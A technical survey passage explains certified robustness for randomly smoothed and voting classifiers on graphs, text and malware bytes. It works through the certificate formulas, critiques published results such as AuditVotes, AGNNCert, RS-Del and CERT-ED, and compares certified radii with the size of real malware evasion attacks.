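*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calculates this limit for inputs with discrete entries. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) does the same for the edges of a graph. Both calculations use only the vote share $p$ of the base classifier's top class on $x$. Among all classifiers with that share, they find the one whose top class would lose the most votes when $x$ becomes $x'$. If that classifier still gives the top class more than half of its votes, the base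 classifier does too.

Suppose each entry keeps its value with probability 0.7, the top class has a vote share of 0.9, and the attacker flips one entry. That entry has its original value in 70 percent of the copies of $x$ but only 30 percent of the copies of $x'$, and the flipped value in the rest. The other entries don't affect the comparison, because $x$ and $x'$ agree on them.

The worst base classifier gives the top class the copies that become rarer after the attack. Taking all copies with the original value uses up 0.7 of its 0.9. The remaining 0.2 has to come from copies with the flipped value, which are $0.7/0.3$ times as common after the attack. The top class therefore keeps at least

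$$0.3 + 0.2 \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.767$$

of the votes, which certifies the prediction against any single flip.

For two flips, there are three groups of copies.

| Values of the two edited entries | Share of copies of $x$ | Share of copies of $x'$ | Top-class votes on $x$ | Top-class votes on $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both original | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| one original, one flipped | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
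| both flipped | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The top class might keep only half of the votes, which could be a tie, so there is no certificate for two flips.

The general calculation has the same form. For $r$ flips, group the copies by the number $j$ of edited entries that show the attacker's value. Group $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the copies of $x$ and $q_j$ of the copies of $x'$, where

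$$p_j = \binom{r}{j}\beta^{\,r-j}(1-\beta)^{j}, \qquad q_j = \binom{r}{j}\beta^{\,j}(1-\beta)^{r-j}.$$

If $h_j$ is the fraction of group $j$ that gets the top label, the guaranteed vote share after the attack is

$$\min_{h}\ \sum_j h_j\, q_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j h_j\, p_j = p, \qquad 0 \le h_j \le 1.$$

Lee and colleagues prove that the step-by-step filling used in the example solves this problem exactly. The filling starts with the group that has the highest ratio $p_j/q_j$ and continues until the share $p$ runs out. They also prove that the answer depends only on how many entries the attacker flips, not on which ones. One short calculation therefore covers every set of $r$ edits, however large the graph.

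The required vote share rises quickly with the budget. At $\beta = 0.7$, a certificate that requires more than half the votes after the attack needs the following vote shares before the attack.

| Flips | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 97.1% |
| 10 | 99.4% |
| 15 | 99.94% |

With more than two classes, the top class can win with less than half of the votes, so it helps to also bound the runner-up's share. In the example, suppose no rival has more than 5 percent of the votes before the attack. After three flips, the top class keeps at least 48.7 percent and no rival can exceed 39.7 percent, so the prediction is certified against three flips instead of one.

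Wang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the base classifier, no method can certify more flips than theirs from the same vote shares and noise. For any larger number of flips, they construct a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed prediction changes or ties. A real network is unlikely to behave as badly as this constructed classifier, so the smoothed classifier may well be robust beyond its certified radius. Lee and colleagues show that the certified radius can be larger when more is known about the base classifier, for instance that it is a decision tree.

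Lowering $\beta$ towards 0.5 makes the copies of $x$ and $x'$ more alike, which makes certificates easier to get. At 0.5, each copy is a random graph unrelated to $x$. No edge edit can then change the prediction, so the verified score is the same at every budget, but the classifier gets no information from the edges.

### Sampling and abstention

Computing the vote shares exactly is infeasible because a list of $n$ entries has $2^n$ possible copies, so evaluators classify a sample of copies and count the labels. If the classifier assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to the top class, the true share could still be below 90 percent, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound. At 99.9 percent confidence, this bound is about 89 percent, which still certifies one flip.

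Sample size limits the certified radius even when the votes are unanimous. A hundred unanimous votes show only that the share is above 93.3 percent, which is enough for three flips at $\beta = 0.7$ but not for four. For a data set with seven classes, Wang and colleagues bound all seven shares at once, which makes each bound a little looser. By their formula, 10,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 99.91 percent, just short of the 99.94 percent needed for 15 flips. With 50,000, the sample size used for their headline results, the bound is 99.98 percent.

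Sometimes the vote is too close to determine which label the smoothed classifier gives. If the base classifier assigns 5,050 of 10,000 copies to one class and 4,950 to another, the lower bound on the leading class's probability is about 49 percent, so either class could be the true majority. A cautious implementation then abstains, which counts as a failure. The confidence level applies to each input separately, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the size of the test set.

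### What Wang and colleagues certified

Wang and colleagues used a version of Cora with 5,429 edges. They trained a graph convolutional network on 20 papers from each of its seven classes and tested the smoothed network on 100 other papers, with $\beta = 0.7$. The smoothed network had a verified robust accuracy of 0.55 at a budget of five edge changes, 0.50 at ten and 0.49 at fifteen.

The perturbation set in this test contains only changes to the target node's own edges, so it excludes attacks that rewire the target's neighbours. The sample of test nodes is also small. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score from 100 independent test nodes is within 13.6 percentage points of the population value at 95 percent confidence.

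The noise is very strong for a graph like Cora, where a node has four neighbours on average. Flipping 30 percent of a node's 2,707 possible connections adds about 810 false neighbours, so true ones make up well under 1 percent of the neighbours in a typical copy. The network probably gets little information from the target's own edges, which would also explain why the score falls by only one point between ten and fifteen changes.

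Wang and colleagues also smoothed a classifier for whole graphs. On MUTAG, it scored 0.45 at five and ten edge changes and 0.40 at fifteen. Lu and colleagues verified ordinary networks exactly and found no prediction that withstood every set of five changes, so smoothing did add stability. But MUTAG has only two classes, so a classifier that gave every molecule the more common label in the test set would score at least 0.5 at any number of edge changes.

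### Separate rates for adding and deleting edges

If the attacker may edit edges anywhere, the noise has to cover the whole graph, which makes equal flip rates unusable. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, nearly all of them unconnected. Flipping 1 percent of the pairs adds about 36,600 false edges to the 5,429 real ones. But a 1 percent flip rate is still far too low to certify much, because an edge that the attacker adds appears in 99 percent of the noisy copies of the edited graph and in only 1 percent of the noisy copies of the original.

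*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) solves this by using two rates. Each existing edge disappears with probability $p_-$, and each missing edge appears with probability $p_+$. In one of the paper's tests, $p_-$ was 0.4 and $p_+$ was 0.00002. On Cora, those rates would delete about 2,170 edges and add about 73, so a copy would still resemble the original. The paper also splits the budget into up to $r_a$ additions and up to $r_d$ deletions.

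Bojchevski and colleagues also made the certificate much faster to compute. In Lee and colleagues' method, the number of groups can grow with the square of the input size, or up to about $n^4$ for a graph with $n$ nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues consider only the edited entries, so they need just $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, whatever the size of the graph.

The effect of the two rates is easiest to see when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges. A random copy of the original graph happens to lose the same $r$ edges with probability $p_-^{\,r}$, and only such copies could also have come from the edited graph. In the worst case, all the wrong votes are among them, so a certificate requires

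$$p > 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_-^{\,r}.$$

At $p_- = 0.8$, the top class needs more than 60 percent of the votes for the prediction to be certified against one deletion, more than 94.6 percent for ten, and more than 99.4 percent for twenty.

Additions are much harder to certify with this noise. If the attacker adds $r$ edges, a copy of the edited graph loses all of them with probability $0.8^r$. Every other copy contains an edge that no copy of the original can have, so the votes on the original don't show how the base classifier labels it. Since $0.8^3$ is 0.51 and $0.8^4$ is 0.41, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than three additions.

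Bojchevski and colleagues found the same imbalance in their experiments, where additions were the hardest edits to certify. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changes in node attributes. APPNP, which spreads scores along the edges like the PageRank classifiers with exact certificates, was more robust when edges changed.

Using separate rates for additions and deletions increased the certified radius for attribute edits to Cora-ML. With both rates at 0.1, the average node had a certified radius of 2.03 for additions and 2.03 for deletions. Deleting with probability 0.6 and adding with probability 0.01 increased the radius to 3.38 for additions and 9.99 for deletions. The paper states that the gap is even wider for edges.

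### Cleaning up the noisy copies

Certifying many added edges requires noise that also adds many edges. Suppose $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$. An edge that the attacker added then appears in 40 percent of the copies of the edited graph and 20 percent of the copies of the original. The two sets of copies are so similar that a vote share of 97.8 percent certifies twenty additions. But on Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges in this experiment, the noise adds about 788,000 false edges to each copy.

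*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans up each noisy copy of the graph before the network labels it. Its best method, SimAug, scores every pair of nodes by how similar their attributes are, using weights trained to predict real edges. It removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds missing ones between similar nodes. The attacker in this setting cannot change attributes, so the cleaning step depends only on the noisy copy. Cleaning therefore counts as part of the base classifier, and the usual certificate applies unchanged.

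The table gives their results for a two-layer graph convolutional network with 10,000 samples per prediction. The test nodes were absent from the graph during training.

| Data | Edits covered | Plain smoothing: clean | Plain smoothing: verified at 20 | With SimAug: clean | With SimAug: verified at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | deletions | 78.1% | 48.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| Citeseer | deletions | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
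| PubMed | deletions | 78.8% | 58.7% | 80.0% | 66.2% |
| Cora-ML | additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Citeseer | additions | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| PubMed | additions | out of memory | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

These scores are higher than the 0.49 that Wang and colleagues reported, and they cover edits anywhere in the graph. But the two studies used different data, and each row here covers only additions or only deletions. Better noise rates account for part of the difference, since plain smoothing already reached 48.8 percent at twenty deletions on Cora-ML.

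Plain smoothing against additions scores the same 14 or 15 percent at every budget, as it would if it gave nearly every node the same label. With SimAug the scores are high, but they barely fall as the budget grows, and on Citeseer and PubMed they don't fall at all. A classifier that ignored the edges and used only attributes would have the same flat curve.

The paper's measurements of homophily, which is how often edges join nodes of the same class, also support this. Homophily is 0.80 in the original Citeseer graph. The noise reduces it to 0.19, and SimAug then raises it to 0.90. Much of the cleaned graph therefore seems to come from the attributes rather than the real edges. The certificates are still valid, but a comparison with an attribute-only classifier would show how much the graph contributes to these scores.

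Lai and colleagues also propose a confidence filter, which drops the votes of copies on which the network's confidence is low. It increased the Cora-ML score at twenty deletions from 61.4 to 66.7 percent. However, the theorem behind it, as printed, can certify a prediction that a single flip reverses. For example, suppose the keep probability is 0.7, 40 percent of all copies vote for class A, 10 percent vote for class B, and the filter drops the rest. A then has 80 percent of the counted votes and B has 20 percent. With these shares, the theorem's bounds after one flip are at least 53.3 percent for A and at most 46.7 percent for B, so it certifies A.

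But all of A's votes may come from copies with the original value of the flipped entry, and all of B's from copies with the other value. After the flip, A has $0.4 \times 0.3/0.7 = 17.1$ percent of all copies and B has $0.1 \times 0.7/0.3 = 23.3$ percent, so B wins. The theorem fails because an edit can also change how many copies the filter drops. The table uses the scores without the filter because they do not have this problem.

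### Replaced words and mixed inputs

In text, the noise can replace words at random. SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) replaces every word of a sentence with a random choice from that word's list of synonyms. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym's list usually overlaps heavily with the original word's, so the randomized copies of the original and attacked sentences overlap as well.

For example, suppose each list has ten words, and replacing a word with a synonym changes one of the ten. After $r$ replacements, the two sentences share a fraction $0.9^r$ of their copies, so the top class can lose at most $1 - 0.9^r$ of the votes. A class that starts with 90 percent of the votes keeps at least 55.6 percent after four replacements but could fall to 49 percent after five, so the certificate covers four. Unlike interval bounds, this bound does not get looser as the network gets deeper.

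*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines random changes to text with random numerical noise in an image. It shows that separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough when an attacker can edit both. For example, if a text edit or an image edit alone could reduce the vote share from 90 to 60 percent, the share would stay above the threshold of one half in each case, but both edits together might push it below. The paper's joint certificate ranks the noisy copies by a single likelihood ratio that covers both text and image.

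They tested it on a safety filter, using pairs of text and image that are harmless separately but hateful together. With up to three words or word pieces added at the end of the text and an image change of size 0.5, verified accuracy was 38 percent. This figure isn't comparable with the graph scores, because the filter flags a pair as unsafe if the unsafe vote share is above 0.0046 percent. At their sample size and confidence level, four unsafe votes out of 10,000 are enough. A filter this easy to trigger may also flag many harmless pairs, which a score computed only on unsafe pairs would not show.

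### Voting without random noise

A vote can also give a certificate that holds with certainty. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) splits the graph into a fixed number $T$ of subgraphs, each with all the nodes and their attributes but only some of the edges. A hash function assigns each edge to one subgraph by turning the names of its two end nodes into a number that looks random but is always the same for that edge. The base classifier labels the target in every subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

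Adding or deleting an edge changes only the subgraph to which the hash function assigns it, so each edit changes at most one vote. The most harmful change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. If the winner has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up has $c_b$, the prediction withstands

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The method counts every vote, so it needs neither sampling nor a confidence bound.

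Suppose 30 subgraphs give 22 votes to the correct class, 6 to a second class and 2 to a third, and the correct class wins ties. Then $M = (22 - 6)/2 = 8$. If eight edits each move one vote from the correct class to the second, the vote is tied at 14 and the prediction stays the same, but a ninth edit could change it.

An attacker may also add new nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network. This version of the method counts every edge of a new node separately, so if each fake account brings five edges, a certificate for eight edge changes covers only one account. Li and Wang therefore also split the graph another way, treating each edge as two arrows and putting all the arrows that leave the same node into the same subgraph. A new node can then influence existing nodes in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. With the same vote counts, the certificate would cover eight fake accounts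 with any number of edges each.

In tests with node injection, where each new node had five edges, the node-based version certified far more than Bi-RS, an earlier method based on random smoothing. The edge-based version did about as well as Bi-RS. Both versions were much faster than Bi-RS because they need $T$ votes instead of tens of thousands. Testing on Cora-ML took about 7 seconds with either version and 1,658 seconds with Bi-RS, and testing on PubMed took about 45 seconds with either version and nearly 17 hours with Bi-RS. Splitting the graph reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy on unedited Cora-ML data from 73 percent to 70 percent with the edge-based version and to 68 percent with the node-based version.

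Li and Wang report verified accuracy of about 70 percent for node classification at a budget of 200 and about 60 percent for graph classification at a budget of 10. The margin cannot exceed the number of subgraphs $T$, so the certified budget cannot exceed $T/2$, and a budget of 200 needs at least 400 subgraphs. The paper's default values of $T$ are 30 and 300, so the node classification result must come from a finer split.

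With such a fine split, a node's own attributes can decide its label regardless of its neighbours, which the scores don't reveal. A node with eight edges has neighbours in at most eight subgraphs. In the others it is isolated, so a message-passing network uses only the node's own attributes and gives the same label every time. With 30 subgraphs, at least 22 votes are therefore identical, which is a majority. These identical votes also form a majority for every node with fewer than 15 edges, or fewer than 200 when there are 400 subgraphs.

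Nodes in Cora-ML have 5.6 edges on average, so for most of them the voting classifier returns the label that the network gives to the node's attributes alone. The certificate is correct, but edge edits fail to change the prediction because it does not use edges. As in the example of Gosch and colleagues, such a classifier can be less accurate than one that uses the graph.

Li and Wang extend their certificate to changes in node attributes, but their proof shows only that such a change has a limited effect on other nodes. If the attacker changes the attributes of the node being classified, every vote can change. Their motivating example is a fake user who edits their profile to avoid detection, and the proof does not cover this attack when that user is the node being classified.

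The method scales to very large graphs. Lai and colleagues ran it on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with 100 subgraphs. The edge-based version had 84.2 percent clean accuracy and 83.0 percent verified accuracy at 30 edits, while the node-based version stayed at 83.5 percent throughout. Adding edges between similar products improved all these figures by less than one point. A product in this network has about 50 edges spread over roughly 40 of the 100 subgraphs, so attributes alone usually decide the vote here too. The accuracy figures are uncertain because Li and Wang reported only 68 percent clean accuracy for their method on this network, with 80 subgraphs, although Lai and colleagues say they used the same settings.

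Voting can also make the prediction depend on how the nodes are numbered, whereas most graph networks' predictions do not. The hash function uses the nodes' names, so renumbering a graph changes how it is split and can change the vote. Accounts and products have permanent names, but the atoms of a molecule do not, so a certificate for one numbering of a molecule does not automatically cover the same molecule with its atoms in another order.

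## How are insertions and deletions in text and files covered?

Many certificates, including interval bounds and SAFER, compare the original and edited inputs one position at a time. They do not work for insertions, because a single insertion shifts everything after it and can change the content of every later position.

Random noise that hides symbols without moving them has the same problem. Smoothing needs the original and edited inputs to share many noisy copies. A masked copy is as long as its source, so adding one byte to a file leaves the two versions with no masked copies in common. If the classifier pads all files to one length, two copies match only when the noise hides every position where the shifted file differs. With 1,000 such positions and a masking probability of 0.97, that happens about once in 17 trillion copies.

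### Deleting symbols at random

RS-Del, the malware method of Huang and colleagues, solves this with noise that shortens the input:

1. Copy the input, delete each symbol with probability $p$, and close the gaps.
2. Let the base classifier label what is left.
3. Repeat for 1,000 copies and take the class with the most votes.
4. Label another 4,000 copies and compute a lower confidence bound $\mu$ on that class's vote share.
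5. Abstain if $\mu$ is below the decision threshold, usually one half. Otherwise compute the certified radius from $\mu$ and $p$.

The proof relies on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both inputs. For "stable" and "tables" it is "table". A random copy of "stable" loses its first letter with probability $p$, which leaves "table" with random deletions. A copy of "tables" loses its last letter with the same probability, which leaves the same distribution of strings. A fraction $p$ of each word's copies therefore has the same distribution, and the base classifier gives each class the same share of votes on those copies.

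Now suppose an attacker replaces $r$ symbols. A copy of the original loses all $r$ of them with probability $p^r$, which puts it in the shared pool. In the worst case, every copy outside the pool voted for the winning class, so the pool supplied only $\mu - (1 - p^r)$ of its votes. The pool makes up the same fraction of the edited input's copies. Even if the winner loses every vote outside it, its share after the attack is at least

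$$\mu - 1 + p^r.$$

For $r$ insertions, a copy of the edited input loses all the new symbols with probability $p^r$ and is then an ordinary copy of the original, so the winner keeps at least $p^r\mu$. For $r$ deletions, the same reasoning gives a bound of $1 - (1-\mu)/p^r$. When the bound for replacements is positive, it is no higher than either of these, and it also holds for any mixture of $r$ edits.

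The noise only has to give the original and edited inputs enough noised copies in common, so it doesn't need to imitate the attack. Deleting symbols at random does this for insertions, deletions and replacements. An inserted symbol disappears when the noise deletes it, and a replacement stops mattering when the noise deletes the old symbol from one input and the new one from the other. Deletion also shortens the base classifier's input, so each vote takes less compute.

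With $p = 0.97$, a vote share of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the winner keeps at least $0.95 - 1 + 0.97^{19} = 0.511$ of the votes after 19 edits. After 20, the bound falls to 0.494, so the certificate covers at most 19 edits. It would cover 21 if the attacker could only insert and 75 if the attacker could only delete.

The paper also lists formulas for attackers limited to certain edits. These formulas count the edits that turn the attacked sequence back into the original, so an attacker's insertion appears in them as a deletion. Anyone who overlooked this would certify 75 insertions in the example instead of the correct 21.

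### The malware study

Huang and colleagues applied RS-Del to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Their main data set, Sleipnir2, combines malware from a public repository with harmless Windows programs, which they collected by installing more than 300 software packages on a clean machine. Its test set has 13,904 files. A second data set, VTFeed, has 27,832 test files from two weeks of submissions to the scanning service VirusTotal. It includes only malware that at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged and harmless files that none flagged.

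Plain MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.9 percent on both. The last column below gives the largest radius a unanimous vote could certify if the vote share were known exactly.

| Data | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
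| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

The verified score of 91 percent at 128 byte edits comes from Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5 percent. Computing this score took 5,000 classifier runs per file, a tiny fraction of what brute force would need.

The ceiling follows from the formula. With $\mu = 1$, the certificate requires $p^r \ge 0.5$, which at $p = 0.995$ allows 138 edits to a file of any length. Sampling lowers this limit to 137, because 4,000 unanimous votes show only that the share is above 99.92 percent. The typical vote was therefore close to unanimous, and the verified score must fall to zero beyond 137 bytes.

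Each of these certificates holds with 95 percent confidence, a looser standard than the 99.9 percent common elsewhere. The stricter level would still give 137 for a unanimous vote, so it would matter mainly for files with closer votes.

The detector still works when each copy of a file loses 99.5 percent of its bytes. A typical file in Sleipnir2 has about 250,000 bytes, so each copy keeps about 1,200, and nearly every byte appears at least once across 1,000 copies. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals, such as byte frequencies, survive heavy deletion, and that these data sets may be easy. The VTFeed results support the second explanation, since a 99 percent deletion rate lowered clean accuracy by 12 points on VTFeed and by less than one point on Sleipnir2. VTFeed's terms of use did not allow the group to process it on their computing cluster, and they report no result for it at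 99.5 percent, so the 91 percent figure comes from Sleipnir2, the easier of the two data sets.

### Favouring the malicious class

Attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to attempt the reverse. RS-Del can therefore lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. If 5 percent is enough, a unanimous malicious vote stays above the threshold until $p^r$ falls below 0.05. At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, this raises the ceiling for malicious files from 138 to 597 edits. The ceiling for harmless files drops to 10, because they need 95 percent of the votes to keep their label.

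In the experiment, this change raised the median radius for malware from 137 to 578 bytes and cut it from 137 to 10 for harmless files. Ordinary errors hardly changed, because the researchers also adjusted the base classifier so that the detector still flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files. It missed 6.6 percent of malware, compared with 6.8 percent before. Lowering the threshold further, to 1 percent, raised the ceiling to 918 but the median for malware only to 582.

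When RS-Del counts edits in machine instructions, it first uses a disassembler, which translates bytes into instructions, to divide the file into instructions and other chunks. At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, the median radius was again 137, now counted in these chunks, with 96.8 percent clean accuracy. This radius can cover more than 137 byte edits, since replacing an instruction several bytes long counts as one edit. However, the certificate counts changes in the disassembler's output, so a single altered byte counts as many edits if it makes the disassembler divide the following code differently.

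### From bytes to words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, moved the method to text, where the symbols are words and there may be many classes. RS-Del requires the winner to keep half of the votes, whereas CERT-ED also bounds the runner-up's share $\mu'$, as some graph certificates do. After $r$ edits the winner has at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$ and the runner-up at most $\mu' + 1 - p^r$, so the label is safe if

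$$p^r > 1 - \frac{\mu - \mu'}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a winner at 65 percent and a runner-up at 15 percent, this rule certifies two word edits, while the older rule certifies one. When there are only two classes, both rules give the same result.

The group tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa, a widely used language network, on five tasks. The table gives the deletion rate they highlight for each.

| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius (words) | Ceiling (words) |
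|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

Spam and unreliable news reach the ceiling because the evidence is spread through the text. Film reviews fall well short of it and lose the most clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that a review's sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which most copies will have lost. At a 99 percent deletion rate, a review keeps about two words, and clean accuracy drops to 68 percent.

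RanMASK hides words instead of deleting them as CERT-ED does, and it certifies only replacements. In a comparison of the two, CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy and larger certified sets on every task except news topics, where the texts are short and hiding words helps by preserving their positions. CERT-ED was also faster, taking 3.3 seconds per film review compared with 13.3 for RanMASK, because deletion shortened the inputs to its base network.

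Text-CRS, a framework published in 2024 by a different group, also offers certificates for inserted and deleted words. It represents a text as a fixed number $n$ of word vectors and limits the total distance the words may move. Huang and colleagues calculate that deleting the first word moves that word to the end and every other word forward by one place, for a total of $2(n-1)$. Text-CRS can certify a total of at most $n$, so by this calculation it cannot certify an arbitrary deletion once $n$ exceeds two, and they left it out of their experiments. The calculation assumes that the text fills all $n$ places. In a text that fills less than half of them, a deletion moves the words a shorter distance, so Text-CRS may still cover it.

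### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90 percent, a 30-word review keeps three words and a 900-word review keeps 90, more than the classifier may need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words $n$:

$$p(n) = \max\Big(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

Above a certain length, every copy keeps about $k$ words on average. For film reviews, $p_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 23$, so the deletion rate for a 920-word review is 97.5 percent. At that rate, the fixed-rate formula would allow up to 27 edits instead of six.

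The older proof no longer applies directly because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length, and therefore its deletion rate. A shared copy may be more likely for one text than for the other. AdaptDel's proof sorts the shared copies by how many words they keep and assumes that the winner's votes came from those that become rarest after the edit. For each radius, a program checks every split of the edits into insertions, deletions and replacements. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep in each group.

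The table gives mean certified radii, measured in words, with clean accuracy in brackets. Two data set names are wrong in the paper's main results table, so the names here follow the paper's other results.

| Task | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| Film reviews | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
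| Spam | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| Unreliable news | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

AdaptDel increased the mean radius by 14 to 32 percent and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean radius on two tasks.

Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. On the spam data, each further word edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about $10^7$, so this gain amounts to only about five more word edits.

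Much of that gain also comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can do too. When CERT-ED's fixed deletion rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, its median certificate on the spam data grows from at least $10^{39}$ texts to at least $10^{67}$, with the same clean accuracy. AdaptDel+ reaches $10^{73}$. Adapting the rate to text length therefore extends the certificate by roughly one word beyond a better-chosen fixed rate.

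### Certificates without random copies

Rocamora and colleagues certify robustness to edits without smoothing. They use convolutional classifiers, which slide small filters along the text. They limit the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If one edit can change the gap between the top two class scores by at most 0.4 and the gap is 1.0, no two edits can close it, so the certified radius is two edits.

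Convolution suits this approach because each filter covers only a short window of neighbouring symbols. An insertion changes only the windows that contain it and shifts the rest, so its effect is limited if the network sums the filter outputs over the whole text. The certificate needs no sampling and applies to the classifier itself rather than to a vote. However, it works only for convolutional networks, and Huang and colleagues describe its accuracy and certified robustness as significantly lower than those of smoothing.

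### Voting over pieces of a program

Malware detectors can also get certificates by voting over fixed pieces of a file, much as AGNNCert votes over subgraphs. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, cut each program into consecutive chunks of $z$ bytes, label each chunk separately and take a majority vote, with ties going to "malicious". A patch that overwrites $s$ bytes in a row touches at most

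$$\Delta = \lceil s/z \rceil + 1$$

chunks. As in AGNNCert, each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so a lead of $2\Delta$ guarantees the label.

Content added at the end of a file mostly creates new chunks, each of which can reduce the lead by only one. Content added earlier would shift everything after it into different chunks. To prevent this, the method first pads the file's header and each of its sections to a whole number of chunks. If an attacker adds a section or lengthens an existing one, the sections that follow still divide in the same places.

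For such additions, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of $\Delta$ votes, which can be one too few. Suppose four chunks of 512 bytes vote three to one for "malicious", and one of the malicious chunks ends in padding at the end of a section. A payload of 512 bytes can fill that padding and spill into a new chunk. If both chunks then vote "benign", "benign" wins three to two, although the rule treated the original lead of two as sufficient. The error should matter little for files with hundreds of chunks.

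They tested the method on files of up to one megabyte from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs. Clean accuracy was 96.1 percent with MalConv as the base classifier and 512-byte chunks.

| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Verified score, one overwritten patch | Verified score, added content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
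| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not reported | 43.1% |
| 100% | not reported | 0% |

Ten percent of a 250,000-byte file is 25,000 bytes, about 200 times the 128 bytes that RS-Del covers. But the chunk method covers those bytes only if they are together, or if new content goes where the padding allows for it. A single byte inserted in the middle of a large section, which RS-Del covers easily, moves the rest of that section into different chunks and can change most of the votes. This gap may matter less in practice, because an insertion in the middle of code tends to break the program, and attackers usually put new content where it won't break anything.

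In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) classify files by their features instead of their bytes. Their system extracts 2,381 features, such as byte counts, header entries and the names of imported libraries, and sorts them into groups of about 50. It makes 50 copies of this feature list, blanks out some groups in each, adds noise to some of the remaining features and takes a majority vote across the copies. The certificate covers changes to the features and does not translate into a number of byte edits, because inserting one block of data can change the byte counts, the file size and several section entries together. The method estimates vote shares with the Wilson score interval, an approximation whose true confidence can be lower than stated.

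| Method | Edits covered | Edits not covered |
|---|---|---|
| RS-Del on bytes | any insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a few hundred bytes | larger changes |
| RS-Del on instructions | the same edits, counted in instructions | edits that make the disassembler divide the code very differently |
| Chunk voting | long overwritten patches; large additions at the end of the file or its sections | insertions or deletions inside a section |
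| Feature voting | changes to a limited part of the feature list | no stated number of byte edits |

### Is 128 bytes a lot?

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malware files and measured how far each moved a file from the original.

| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| HField | header fields that do not affect the program | 17 bytes |
| HDOS | unused bytes in an old part of the header | 58 bytes |
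| Disp | moves pieces of code to a new section | 17.2 KB |
| Slack | fills unused space in the file | 34.7 KB |
| GAMMA | adds sections copied from harmless programs | 2.1 MB |

A radius of 128 bytes covers the typical change made by the two header attacks, which rarely fooled even the unprotected detector. The other three attacks change at least 130 times as much, far more than this radius covers. The researchers call certification against these larger attacks an open challenge.

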